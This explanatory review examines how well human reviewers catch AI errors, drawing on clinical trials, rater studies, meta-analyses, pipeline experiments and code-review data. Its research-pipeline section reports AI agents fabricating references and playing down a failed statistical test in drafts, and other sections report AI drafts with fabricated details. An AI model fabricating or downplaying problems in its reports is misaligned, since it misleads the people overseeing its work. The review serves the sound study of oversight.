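| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most directly. Anchoring on the AI helped here because the AI was usually right. If judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion weakens the AI's influence, it presumably does so whether the AI is right or wrong. The value of judging first therefore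 depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether the reviewer gets those cases right.

A first answer is also useful because it records what the reviewer would have decided alone. Without it, nobody could have known that the failing AI was making people perform worse than they would have on their own. Schlicker and colleagues add that making independent judgements may help doctors keep their skills, though it takes longer.

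### Errors people catch less often with AI help

The largest of these experiments uses errors that models made naturally. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, judging whether a model was being deceptive, and deciding whether a plan for a robot was dangerous. The team chose questions that were hard for both people and models, so the error rates are again much higher than in ordinary use.

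Some raters worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, listed in random order with a short rationale for each. A third set worked with a version of Google's Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

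| | Unaided | With Sonnet's suggestions | Unaided | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used for comparison | Sonnet | Sonnet | Gemini | Gemini |
| Committee right where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Committee right where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Committee right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Sonnet got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong. Unaided committees were right on 13 of those, while committees with suggestions were right on only 7. The suggestions made little difference to overall accuracy (bottom row), so an organisation that uses people to catch a model's errors would lose nearly half of the catches without seeing any real change in that figure.

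A similar pattern appeared in the questions about robots. In one group of detailed plans, unaided committees recognised 89.7% of the dangerous ones, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. The help did make people more accurate about safe plans. Only 11 people gave all the unaided ratings of robot plans, so a few unusually careful raters could account for some of the difference.

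Seeing several options did little to help people spot a wrong one. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. Among raters who picked one of the suggestions, only 11% chose the right one on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which reply people would prefer in an emotional conversation. Picking at random would have produced the right answer more often. The raters couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they must have found the same wrong answers convincing on their own. Doctors who choose among several AI drafts in a clinic may have the same problem.

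Gemini's method was meant to leave people the subtasks on which it had low confidence. But on questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the subtasks itself and left none for the rater in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

The help was useful on some tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about when it is fair to treat groups of people differently, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions.

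Shi and colleagues warn that none of these comparisons shows what effect the AI help had. They ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't establish that raters were randomly assigned to conditions. The raters also didn't always see the answers that served as the comparison. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models in the comparison could search the web, but the versions that helped the raters could not.

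The team's first comparison on the factual set was skewed because more than seven unaided people had answered each question, compared with about three in the other conditions. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unaided raters looked better than they were until the team removed the extra answers.

People could still raise accuracy if someone knew when to trust them. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of questions. A perfect judge who always chose the right answer when either Sonnet or the unaided committee had it would be right on 78.0%. Adding a second model instead of people could raise accuracy less. On the held-out test questions, a perfect judge choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would be right on 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for either model paired with people. This is because the two models shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people.

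Shi and colleagues tried to capture this gain by routing, using confidence scores to decide whether to accept the person's answer or the model's. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence score, score adjustment and human–model pairing. Even when they kept the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

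Routing failed because the confidence scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer from Sonnet, there was a 73% chance that the right one had the higher confidence score. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement within the human committees. Random guessing would give 50%. People who worked with Gemini's subtasks became more confident, so the routing rule chose their answers more often, but the combined result was no better than with unaided raters.

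### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Single experiments differ so much that researchers also pool them in meta-analyses. These put results on a common scale with a measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

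*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same team (October 2026), addresses the same question for generative AI only. The two papers have almost no experiments in common.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
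| Person with AI, compared with person alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of person or AI alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

A *g* of 0.53 means that an average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone, if scores follow a bell curve. A person with AI can still score lower than the better of the two working alone, because the AI alone often outscores the combination, as in the trial where doctors rose from 75% to at most 85% with help from an AI that scored 87% alone.

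The negative figure for 2026 rests on much less evidence than the positive one, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the negative figure shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits from AI, so the positive figure of 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

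AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. A model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which tends to leave out the newest models.

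Neither analysis is mainly about review. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which resembles review, but most of the experiments tested whether AI helps people do a task. Also, *g* doesn't separate the errors people caught from the right answers they changed to wrong ones. The 2026 analysis included only papers that reported how well people did alone, so it would have excluded an experiment that compared AI drafts with and without a reviewer unless the experiment also had people write the replies from scratch.

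An organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to compare the reviewer and AI together with the AI alone. The most useful finding for this comparison, from 2024, is that people and AI together beat either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46 over the people alone), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

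| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, upgrading the model could make review harmful in this way too. But average accuracy alone doesn't determine whether review is harmful. Shi and colleagues' unaided committees were slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall, yet they were right on more than a third of the questions it got wrong.

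## Trials of whole workflows with and without human review

Most of the experiments described so far score a single judgement, such as whether a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis. A workflow trial scores the finished product, such as a letter that a doctor has corrected and signed. Some trials also score the product without review, so they directly measure what review adds. The errors in these trials are usually the AI's own, which makes them more realistic than planted errors. But nobody knows in advance where they are, so the results depend on the graders.

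### Doctors' edits to AI drafts

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 earlier studies of AI-written medical documents, none of which graded the documents after a doctor had edited them.

Their own trial, at Kyoto University Hospital, used the records of six invented eye patients. Eight doctors used AI to draft a discharge summary and a referral letter for each patient, then edited both. Nine other doctors wrote the same documents from templates without AI. The unedited AI drafts formed a third group. Specialists then graded every document from 0 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

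| | Discharge summaries | Referral letters |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Doctor alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| AI draft, edited by a doctor | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Editing raised the drafts' grades by 1.8 and 2.7 points. The edited drafts also scored higher than the documents doctors wrote alone, but in the main analysis this difference was statistically significant only for referral letters. The trial was small, and a single specialist graded each case. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that was modest even when the trial ran in early 2025.

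A study in Seoul by Song, Park and colleagues, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (October 2025), found much less benefit from editing. Six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other doctors rated all the notes from 1 to 5.

| | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited by a doctor | Doctor alone |
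|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Clinical usefulness | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |

The doctors' edits made the drafts more concise but slightly less correct and complete. These losses were tiny, and were no longer statistically significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first time each rater saw a case, but there is no sign that editing made these drafts more accurate.

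The quality of the drafts probably explains much of the difference between the two hospitals. The Seoul team had trained its model on 592 of the hospital's own cases, and the model's drafts were better than the doctors' own notes on everything except conciseness. The Kyoto drafts were worse than the notes doctors wrote alone. This fits the earlier arithmetic and the pooled experiments, which suggest that review adds less when the AI's work is better.

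### Two kinds of error in a children's emergency department

Average grades don't show which errors a reviewer removes. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that counted errors. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an AI model and checked by a doctor. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

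| Error in the AI drafts | Found in drafts | Corrected by doctors | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the child's record | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 | 16 |

By these figures, the doctors caught 82% of the unsupported statements and 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. The counts are small, but the 95% intervals, 62% to 93% and 13% to 48%, don't overlap. These intervals treat each error as independent, which may not hold if one abbreviation went wrong in several drafts. Yesil suggests that doctors easily spot a claim that the record doesn't support but skim past a plausible expansion of an abbreviation.

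The overall catch rate of 55% describes neither kind of error well, and it would change with the model. If a new model made half as many unsupported statements but just as many abbreviation errors, the same doctors, working just as carefully, would catch only 45% of its errors. A hospital that measured its doctors' catch rate with one model therefore couldn't assume the rate would be the same with the next.

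The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so their review would have looked thorough to a manager who counted edits. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the final documents to find the errors that remain after review.

The remaining errors seem to have done little damage. None of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records was rated as seriously consequential. Only 58 of those records were AI-drafted, however, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%. Families in the two groups understood the documents about equally well, but no group received unreviewed drafts, so the trial can't show whether families would have understood those less well.

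### Human gates in an AI research pipeline

The clearest attempt to compare a workflow with and without human review comes from social science. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a pipeline in which AI agents choose a research question, analyse a dataset and write a paper. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones.

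In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own analysis code. In another 100, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the statistics instead, and a person made decisions at three points, which the paper calls gates. That person chose the research question, judged whether the proposed method could support a causal claim, and decided whether to approve the paper. Three experts graded the results by majority vote.

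| | Agents alone | Fixed code and human gates |
|---|---|---|
| The data can answer the question | 37% | 83% |
| The method can support a causal claim | 31% | 65% |
| The text matches the results | 29% | 78% |
| Run counted as a critical failure | 72% | 16% |

Invented references and other fabrications fell the most. They were the main problem in 21 unconstrained runs and 3 constrained ones.

Failure rates also varied less between datasets with the changes. Without them, the rates ranged from 64% (on UK Biobank, a large health dataset, and on a survey of older Chinese adults) to 88% (on population registers from Qing-dynasty China). With them, the rates ranged from 12% to 20%. A stable error rate would be useful to an organisation that needs predictable results, but each dataset had only 25 runs, so the four rates with the changes represent 3, 4, 4 and 5 failures. Chance alone usually produces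 more variation than that, so the true rates could differ quite a lot.

### Fixed code compared with human gates

Zhu and colleagues introduced the gates and the fixed code together, so their main experiment can't separate the two effects. They therefore ran a follow-up on two of the datasets, with 20 runs for each combination. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Failures | 95% interval |
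|---|---|---|
| Fixed code and human gates | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8% to 42% |
| Fixed code only | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18% to 57% |
| Human gates only | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26% to 66% |
| Neither | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% |

Only the difference between making both changes and making neither is clear. If those two set-ups really failed equally often, a gap at least as large as 4 failures against 14 would occur about 0.4% of the time. An organisation that already uses fixed code would care most about the gap between the first two rows, which measures the effect of adding the gates. If the gates had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur 48% of the time. Reliably detecting a real drop in the failure rate from 35% to 20% would take about 140 runs of each set-up.

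With the rows combined, the gates lowered the failure rate by an average of 20 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0 to 40), and the fixed code lowered it by 30 (roughly 10 to 50). The evidence that fixed code helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that gates help, but the experiment is too small to show which helps more.

Zhu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the gates and the fixed code reinforce each other, because removing both raised failures by 50 points, more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone (15 and 25 points). In percentage points, however, their effects seem to overlap, since the gates prevented 25 failures per 100 runs without the fixed code but only 15 with it. The fixed code may have left fewer failures for the gates to catch. There is too little data to settle this, and the paper acknowledges the same limit on its own interpretation.

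One run shows how fixed code and a human gatekeeper can work together. The agents proposed to measure whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and the fixed code tested this and found that they weren't. The AI played the problem down in early drafts and took it more seriously in later ones, but nothing the agents tried solved it. The gatekeeper then refused to approve the paper.

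The automatic test doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but someone still had to decide what its result meant for the paper. Other defects, such as a question that isn't worth asking, have no automatic test.

### Runs that end without a paper

Zhu and colleagues count the insurance run as a success, along with every other run in which the gatekeeper withheld approval because of a flaw. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers from being released. But the unconstrained pipeline couldn't stop a run, so every flaw there counted as a failure.

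The paper doesn't report how many runs the gatekeepers stopped. In the constrained pipeline, 35 of the 100 runs failed the test for a sound causal method, but only 16 runs counted as failures, so at least 19 must have ended without approval. That leaves at most 65 sound papers, up from 28 without the changes. Of the papers that got through, at least 16 in 81, or about 20%, were flawed.

Whether the changes made the pipeline more predictable depends on how one counts stopped runs. The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen runs end in the same kind of outcome, assuming the gatekeepers stopped exactly 19 runs.

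| | Sound paper | Flawed paper | No paper | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 28% | 72% | – | 60% |
| With both changes, a stop counted as a success | 84% | 16% | – | 73% |
| With both changes, a stop counted separately | 65% | 16% | 19% | 48% |

The pipeline became more predictable for a journal that only wants to avoid flawed papers, because the journal can treat a stopped run as a good outcome. A researcher who needs an answer by a deadline would find the pipeline much more useful than before but harder to predict, because there are now three possible outcomes. These figures compare kinds of outcome across different research questions, so they don't measure how often repeated runs on the same input agree.

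Counting stops as successes also makes it harder to tell whether the gatekeepers showed good judgement. In the follow-up, someone who stopped 43% of the fixed-code runs at random would also have cut failures from 35% to 20%. Knowing the number of stops in each cell would help to rule this out. The experts who graded the runs weren't told which pipeline had produced each one, but a record that ended with a refusal to publish could only have come from a pipeline with gates, so the grading wasn't fully blind.

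Zhu and colleagues also didn't have different gatekeepers judge the same run, and they say they don't know how much gatekeepers would disagree or how long each decision took. The gatekeepers' decisions resemble those of the NeurIPS committees, which reached opposite verdicts on about a quarter of papers, so some runs might well have ended differently with another gatekeeper.

### Rejecting or correcting a clinical AI agent

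When the patient is already in hospital, the reviewer can't stop the run and has to correct the AI instead. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different kinds of feedback do this.

They replayed 300 medical cases, most of them real hospital admissions, to seven AI systems. The systems saw test results in the order in which they had become available and recommended tests, treatment and next steps at each stage. No patient received care based on these recommendations. The team took runs that contained an error and froze each one at the first error it could act on. It then continued each run in four ways:

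- with no feedback
- with a message that the decision had not been accepted and should be reconsidered
- with a structured correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reasons for it
- with the same correction written as ordinary prose

Every version received the same new medical evidence, so differences between them should come mainly from the feedback. People with clinical backgrounds rated 150 of these errors and what followed, without knowing which feedback the AI had received. Senior doctors settled the larger disagreements.

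| Feedback | Error gone at the next decision | New unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a decision without giving a reason was no better than giving no feedback. The prose correction removed 72.6% of the errors, about as many as the structured one, so the benefit came from the correction's content rather than its format.

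In the earlier formula, *r* is the chance that a flagged output ends up right. Chen and colleagues provide a rough real-world estimate of *r* for wrong outputs. The error was gone and the next decision was medically defensible and safe in 15% of cases after a bare rejection and 56% after a structured correction. The arithmetic for the invented clinics suggested that hurried doctors might do better by pressing "regenerate" than by rewriting, but these results suggest that this may not hold when an AI agent is already following a mistaken plan. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents moved on to the next decision instead of redoing the old one.

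A correction could also be followed by new trouble. The outcomes after 100 structured corrections would be roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Error fixed, next decision defensible, no new unsafe problem | 40 |
| Error fixed, but a new unsafe problem followed | 21 |
| Error fixed, but the next decision was still not defensible | 13 |
| Error not fixed | 26 |

New unsafe problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after a structured correction than after a bare rejection (95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). One possible cause is that the AI may keep following a correction after new test results have made it out of date. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after corrections and 13% after rejections. By a rough calculation, these claims account for about a third of the increase.

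An AI judge found the errors, so the experiment doesn't test whether a doctor would have noticed them. An AI model also wrote the corrections, using the judge's description of each error. The clinical raters considered 72% of the corrections valid and thought that 9% introduced a new risk. Doctors who knew the patient might write better corrections, or vaguer ones if they were in a hurry. Most of the errors came from small open-weight models that are well behind the current best.

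### How far the clinicians agreed

The clinicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Before the main ratings, ten of them independently judged the same 50 decisions that the AI judge had marked as errors. The table shows their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges.

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the decision contain an error that needs correcting? | 0.28 |
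| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Is it clinically unacceptable? | 0.04 |

The last figure is barely above chance. All 50 decisions were suspected errors, so agreement might be higher on a normal mix of good and bad decisions. In the main study, the clinical raters and senior doctors confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. Structured corrections still removed those confirmed errors more often than rejections did, by 54 points.

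Because the two kinds of feedback had such different effects, inconsistency between reviewers matters for predictability. If one doctor corrects an agent's decision and another lets it pass, the AI will often make different decisions throughout the rest of the patient's care.

Of the runs on the Chinese hospital's admissions that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A hospital that checked only the final diagnosis would miss these decisions. Scoring the finished product is the main strength of workflow trials, but it can be a weakness when the AI makes many decisions along the way.

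### Repeating the same case

None of these five studies reports how often the same input leads to the same outcome after review. Zhu and colleagues ran their pipeline many times on each dataset, but each run could pursue a different question. Chen and colleagues started from identical medical histories to compare types of feedback, not to measure how much repeated runs with the same feedback differ.

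The Kyoto trial came closest to testing whether human review makes outputs predictable. Each of the eight doctors used the model to generate a new draft letter from each of the same six patient records and then edited it, which produced eight final letters per patient. Takayama and colleagues could have compared those eight letters, but they report only the grades.

If the published intervals treat each document as a separate observation, those grades had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for edited drafts, 1.6 to 1.7 for unedited drafts, and 2.2 to 2.4 for documents that doctors wrote alone. Editing may have made quality slightly more even, but edited drafts also scored closer to the top of the scale, where grades have less room to vary. Two letters with the same grade can also give a patient different advice.

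In the Seoul study, all six doctors edited the same draft of each note, so any differences between their final versions came from the doctors. An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five doctors removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. Two doctors picked at random from the six therefore had a two in three chance of treating it the same way. This is only one error, but it is a direct example of the same draft leading to different records.

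Song and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the edited notes overlapped with the AI drafts and with notes the same doctors had written without AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with the doctors' own notes. Only one doctor rewrote the drafts heavily, with an overlap of 0.54. Doctors who edit this lightly will probably produce similar notes from the same draft, but if the model gave each of them a different draft, those differences would carry over into the patients' records.

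## What review costs in time and throughput

Even a doctor who changes almost nothing in an AI draft has to read it, and a faster model doesn't shorten the reading. Suppose a doctor takes 6 minutes to write a reply unaided. With AI, the doctor spends half a minute telling the software what the reply should cover, half a minute waiting for the draft and 2 minutes checking it. The reply now takes 3 minutes, so the doctor is only twice as fast even if every draft is perfect.

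In general, the speedup can't exceed

*H* / (*P* + *L* + *V*)

where *H* is the time the task takes unaided, and *P*, *L* and *V* are the times spent specifying the task, waiting for the output and checking it. Lijo compares this ceiling to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Correcting drafts takes more time and lowers the speedup further. An instant model that needed no instructions would raise the ceiling in this example only from 2 to 3.

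### Why work piles up in front of a reviewer

A process with several steps can't run faster than its slowest step. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt called this idea the theory of constraints, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies it to software teams. Once AI produces work faster than people can check it, producing more only makes the review queue longer.

Long waits start well before a reviewer reaches full capacity. Suppose one reviewer can review 10 items an hour on average and takes them in order of arrival. If items arrive at random and review times vary at random (Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed review times), the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is 1 / (10 − *arrivals per hour*) hours.

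| Arrivals per hour | Average time per item | Average number waiting or under review | 1 item in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 | 36 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 | 1.5 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 | 3 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 | 6 hours |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 an hour, a rise of 19%, quadruples the average time each item takes. The review itself still takes 6 minutes on average, and the item spends the other 114 minutes waiting. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing.

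More careful checking also increases delays. If 8 items arrive each hour and the reviewer starts spending 7.2 minutes on each instead of 6, the average time from arrival to completed review rises from half an hour to three hours.

The last column of the table matters for predictability because a busy reviewer might make the content of replies more consistent but their timing much less so. The formula assumes that the reviewer keeps the same pace however long the queue gets, but real reviewers may rush or skip items.

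### Expert review of office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much of the time AI saves on longer tasks is left after review. The benchmark used 220 tasks, such as preparing a presentation or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. Experts estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average to do by hand. Assessing a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes.

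The paper then calculates how fast an expert who reviews every draft would work. In one scenario, the expert reviews a single draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft fails. In another, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes. A draft passes if graders preferred it to a human expert's work. The table shows speed relative to an unaided expert, so anything below 1 is slower than not using AI.

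| Model | Drafts that pass | Model's time alone | One draft, then redo by hand | New drafts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5, the best of these four models from 2024 and 2025, worked 90 times as fast as an expert, but review and rework reduce the speedup to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. An expert who kept asking GPT-5 for new drafts would review 2.6 of them per task, which takes about 280 minutes. With GPT-4o, the expert would need more than twice as long as someone working without AI.

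These figures are calculated from average times, and nobody timed experts working this way. Some of the assumptions are unfavorable to the model. A failed draft is assumed to save the expert no time, even if it failed only because the human's version was better. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing drafts as bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, the same formula would give a speedup of about 2.2.

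Other assumptions favour the model. The calculation treats review as perfect and, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts were catastrophic.

Lijo calculates a range instead of choosing between these assumptions. If failed drafts took no time to fix, GPT-5's speedup would reach its ceiling of 3.6, so the true figure for this workflow lies between 1.12 and 3.6. Newer models pass more often, but even a perfect model that answered instantly couldn't exceed a speedup of 3.7 (404 / 109) unless experts also reviewed faster.

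### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues in their own projects. METR randomly chose which issues they could use AI on. Issues took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them faster. Because the trial timed whole tasks, the headline result doesn't show how much of the extra time went on checking the AI's work.

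Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how one averages. The typical issue took 19% longer with AI, but total hours rose by 24%, or by 34% without adjusting for the longer forecast times of the AI group's issues. A statistical method suited to such a small group of developers gave an interval from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. Because each issue was done only once, either with or without AI, the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues.

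The trial also recorded how long developers spent fixing code after a reviewer sent it back. This averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the tools and developers' experience with them have changed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR started in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

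People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported that AI increased their speed by a median factor of 3, but the value of their work by a median factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR warns that such reports can be badly wrong. In the early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points.

In METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. There was no group without AI. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This shows that a better model can still save a lot of human time, at least on a task where people can do much of the checking by running the program and timing it.

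### Replies to patients

Hospital software logs each step of answering a message, so it can time reviews like the one the dizzy patient's doctor does. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that AI drafts reduced the time to answer a message by 6.76% at the New York health system where staff used 19.4% of them. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message.

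But the system drafted a reply to every message, and staff never answered 80% of them, so it wrote four unneeded drafts for each message that got an answer. If the 20 seconds is the average saving per answered message, staff would lose all of it by spending 5 seconds on each unneeded draft.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found no time saving at a Dutch hospital. It analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they kept hardly any of it.

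| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft and kept at least 10% | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Started from the draft and kept less than 10% | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

The figures are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals. Useful drafts cut writing time by 14 seconds but added 19 seconds of reading. The difference in total time between useful drafts and blank pages was not statistically significant. Even if writing had taken no time, the 53 seconds of reading would have limited the speedup to about threefold.

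Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three groups may have differed. Replies based on useful drafts were about 60% longer than those written from scratch (54 words versus 34). Patients may have received more detail for the same clinician time, or the replies may have been longer without being more informative.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the largest analysis, which measures editing rather than time. The study, presented in July 2026, used 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors to compare AI drafts with the replies clinicians would write. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions or contained irrelevant or wrong medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her the drug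 might require a change in diet, but the doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

A doctor can't fix a draft like that by editing it, and has to work out the right question and start again. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that drafts help substantially only if doctors change less than 30% of the text, and that changing 75% may take longer than writing from scratch. Adapting the models to each doctor's writing style reduced the editing needed by 26%. The team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

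### Code review as AI writes more

Software companies show most clearly what happens when AI increases the amount of work to review. Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues usually check before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer.

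| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Checked by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received written comments from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Received an automated review | 19% | 84% |

By a rough estimate from these figures, the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer therefore did about as much detailed checking as before, and people either approved most of the additional pull requests without comment or didn't review them. By the end, the company was producing about as many pull requests without human review as it had produced in total in early 2025.

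Waiting times show the same pressure. In 2025, the time within which 90% of pull requests were finished rose to a peak of about 66 hours. It fell again in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through detailed human review, not because people reviewed faster. For pull requests that received written comments from a person, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

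Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the delay came from reviewers, not rework. But the company didn't assign the labels at random, and AI-written changes might have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

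This is one company with generous AI budgets, but others report similar strain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites 2025 figures from the software vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the share of code changes that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta automated the review of more than 535,000 low-risk changes, and the median review took 35% less time than human review, probably in part because the changes were simple.

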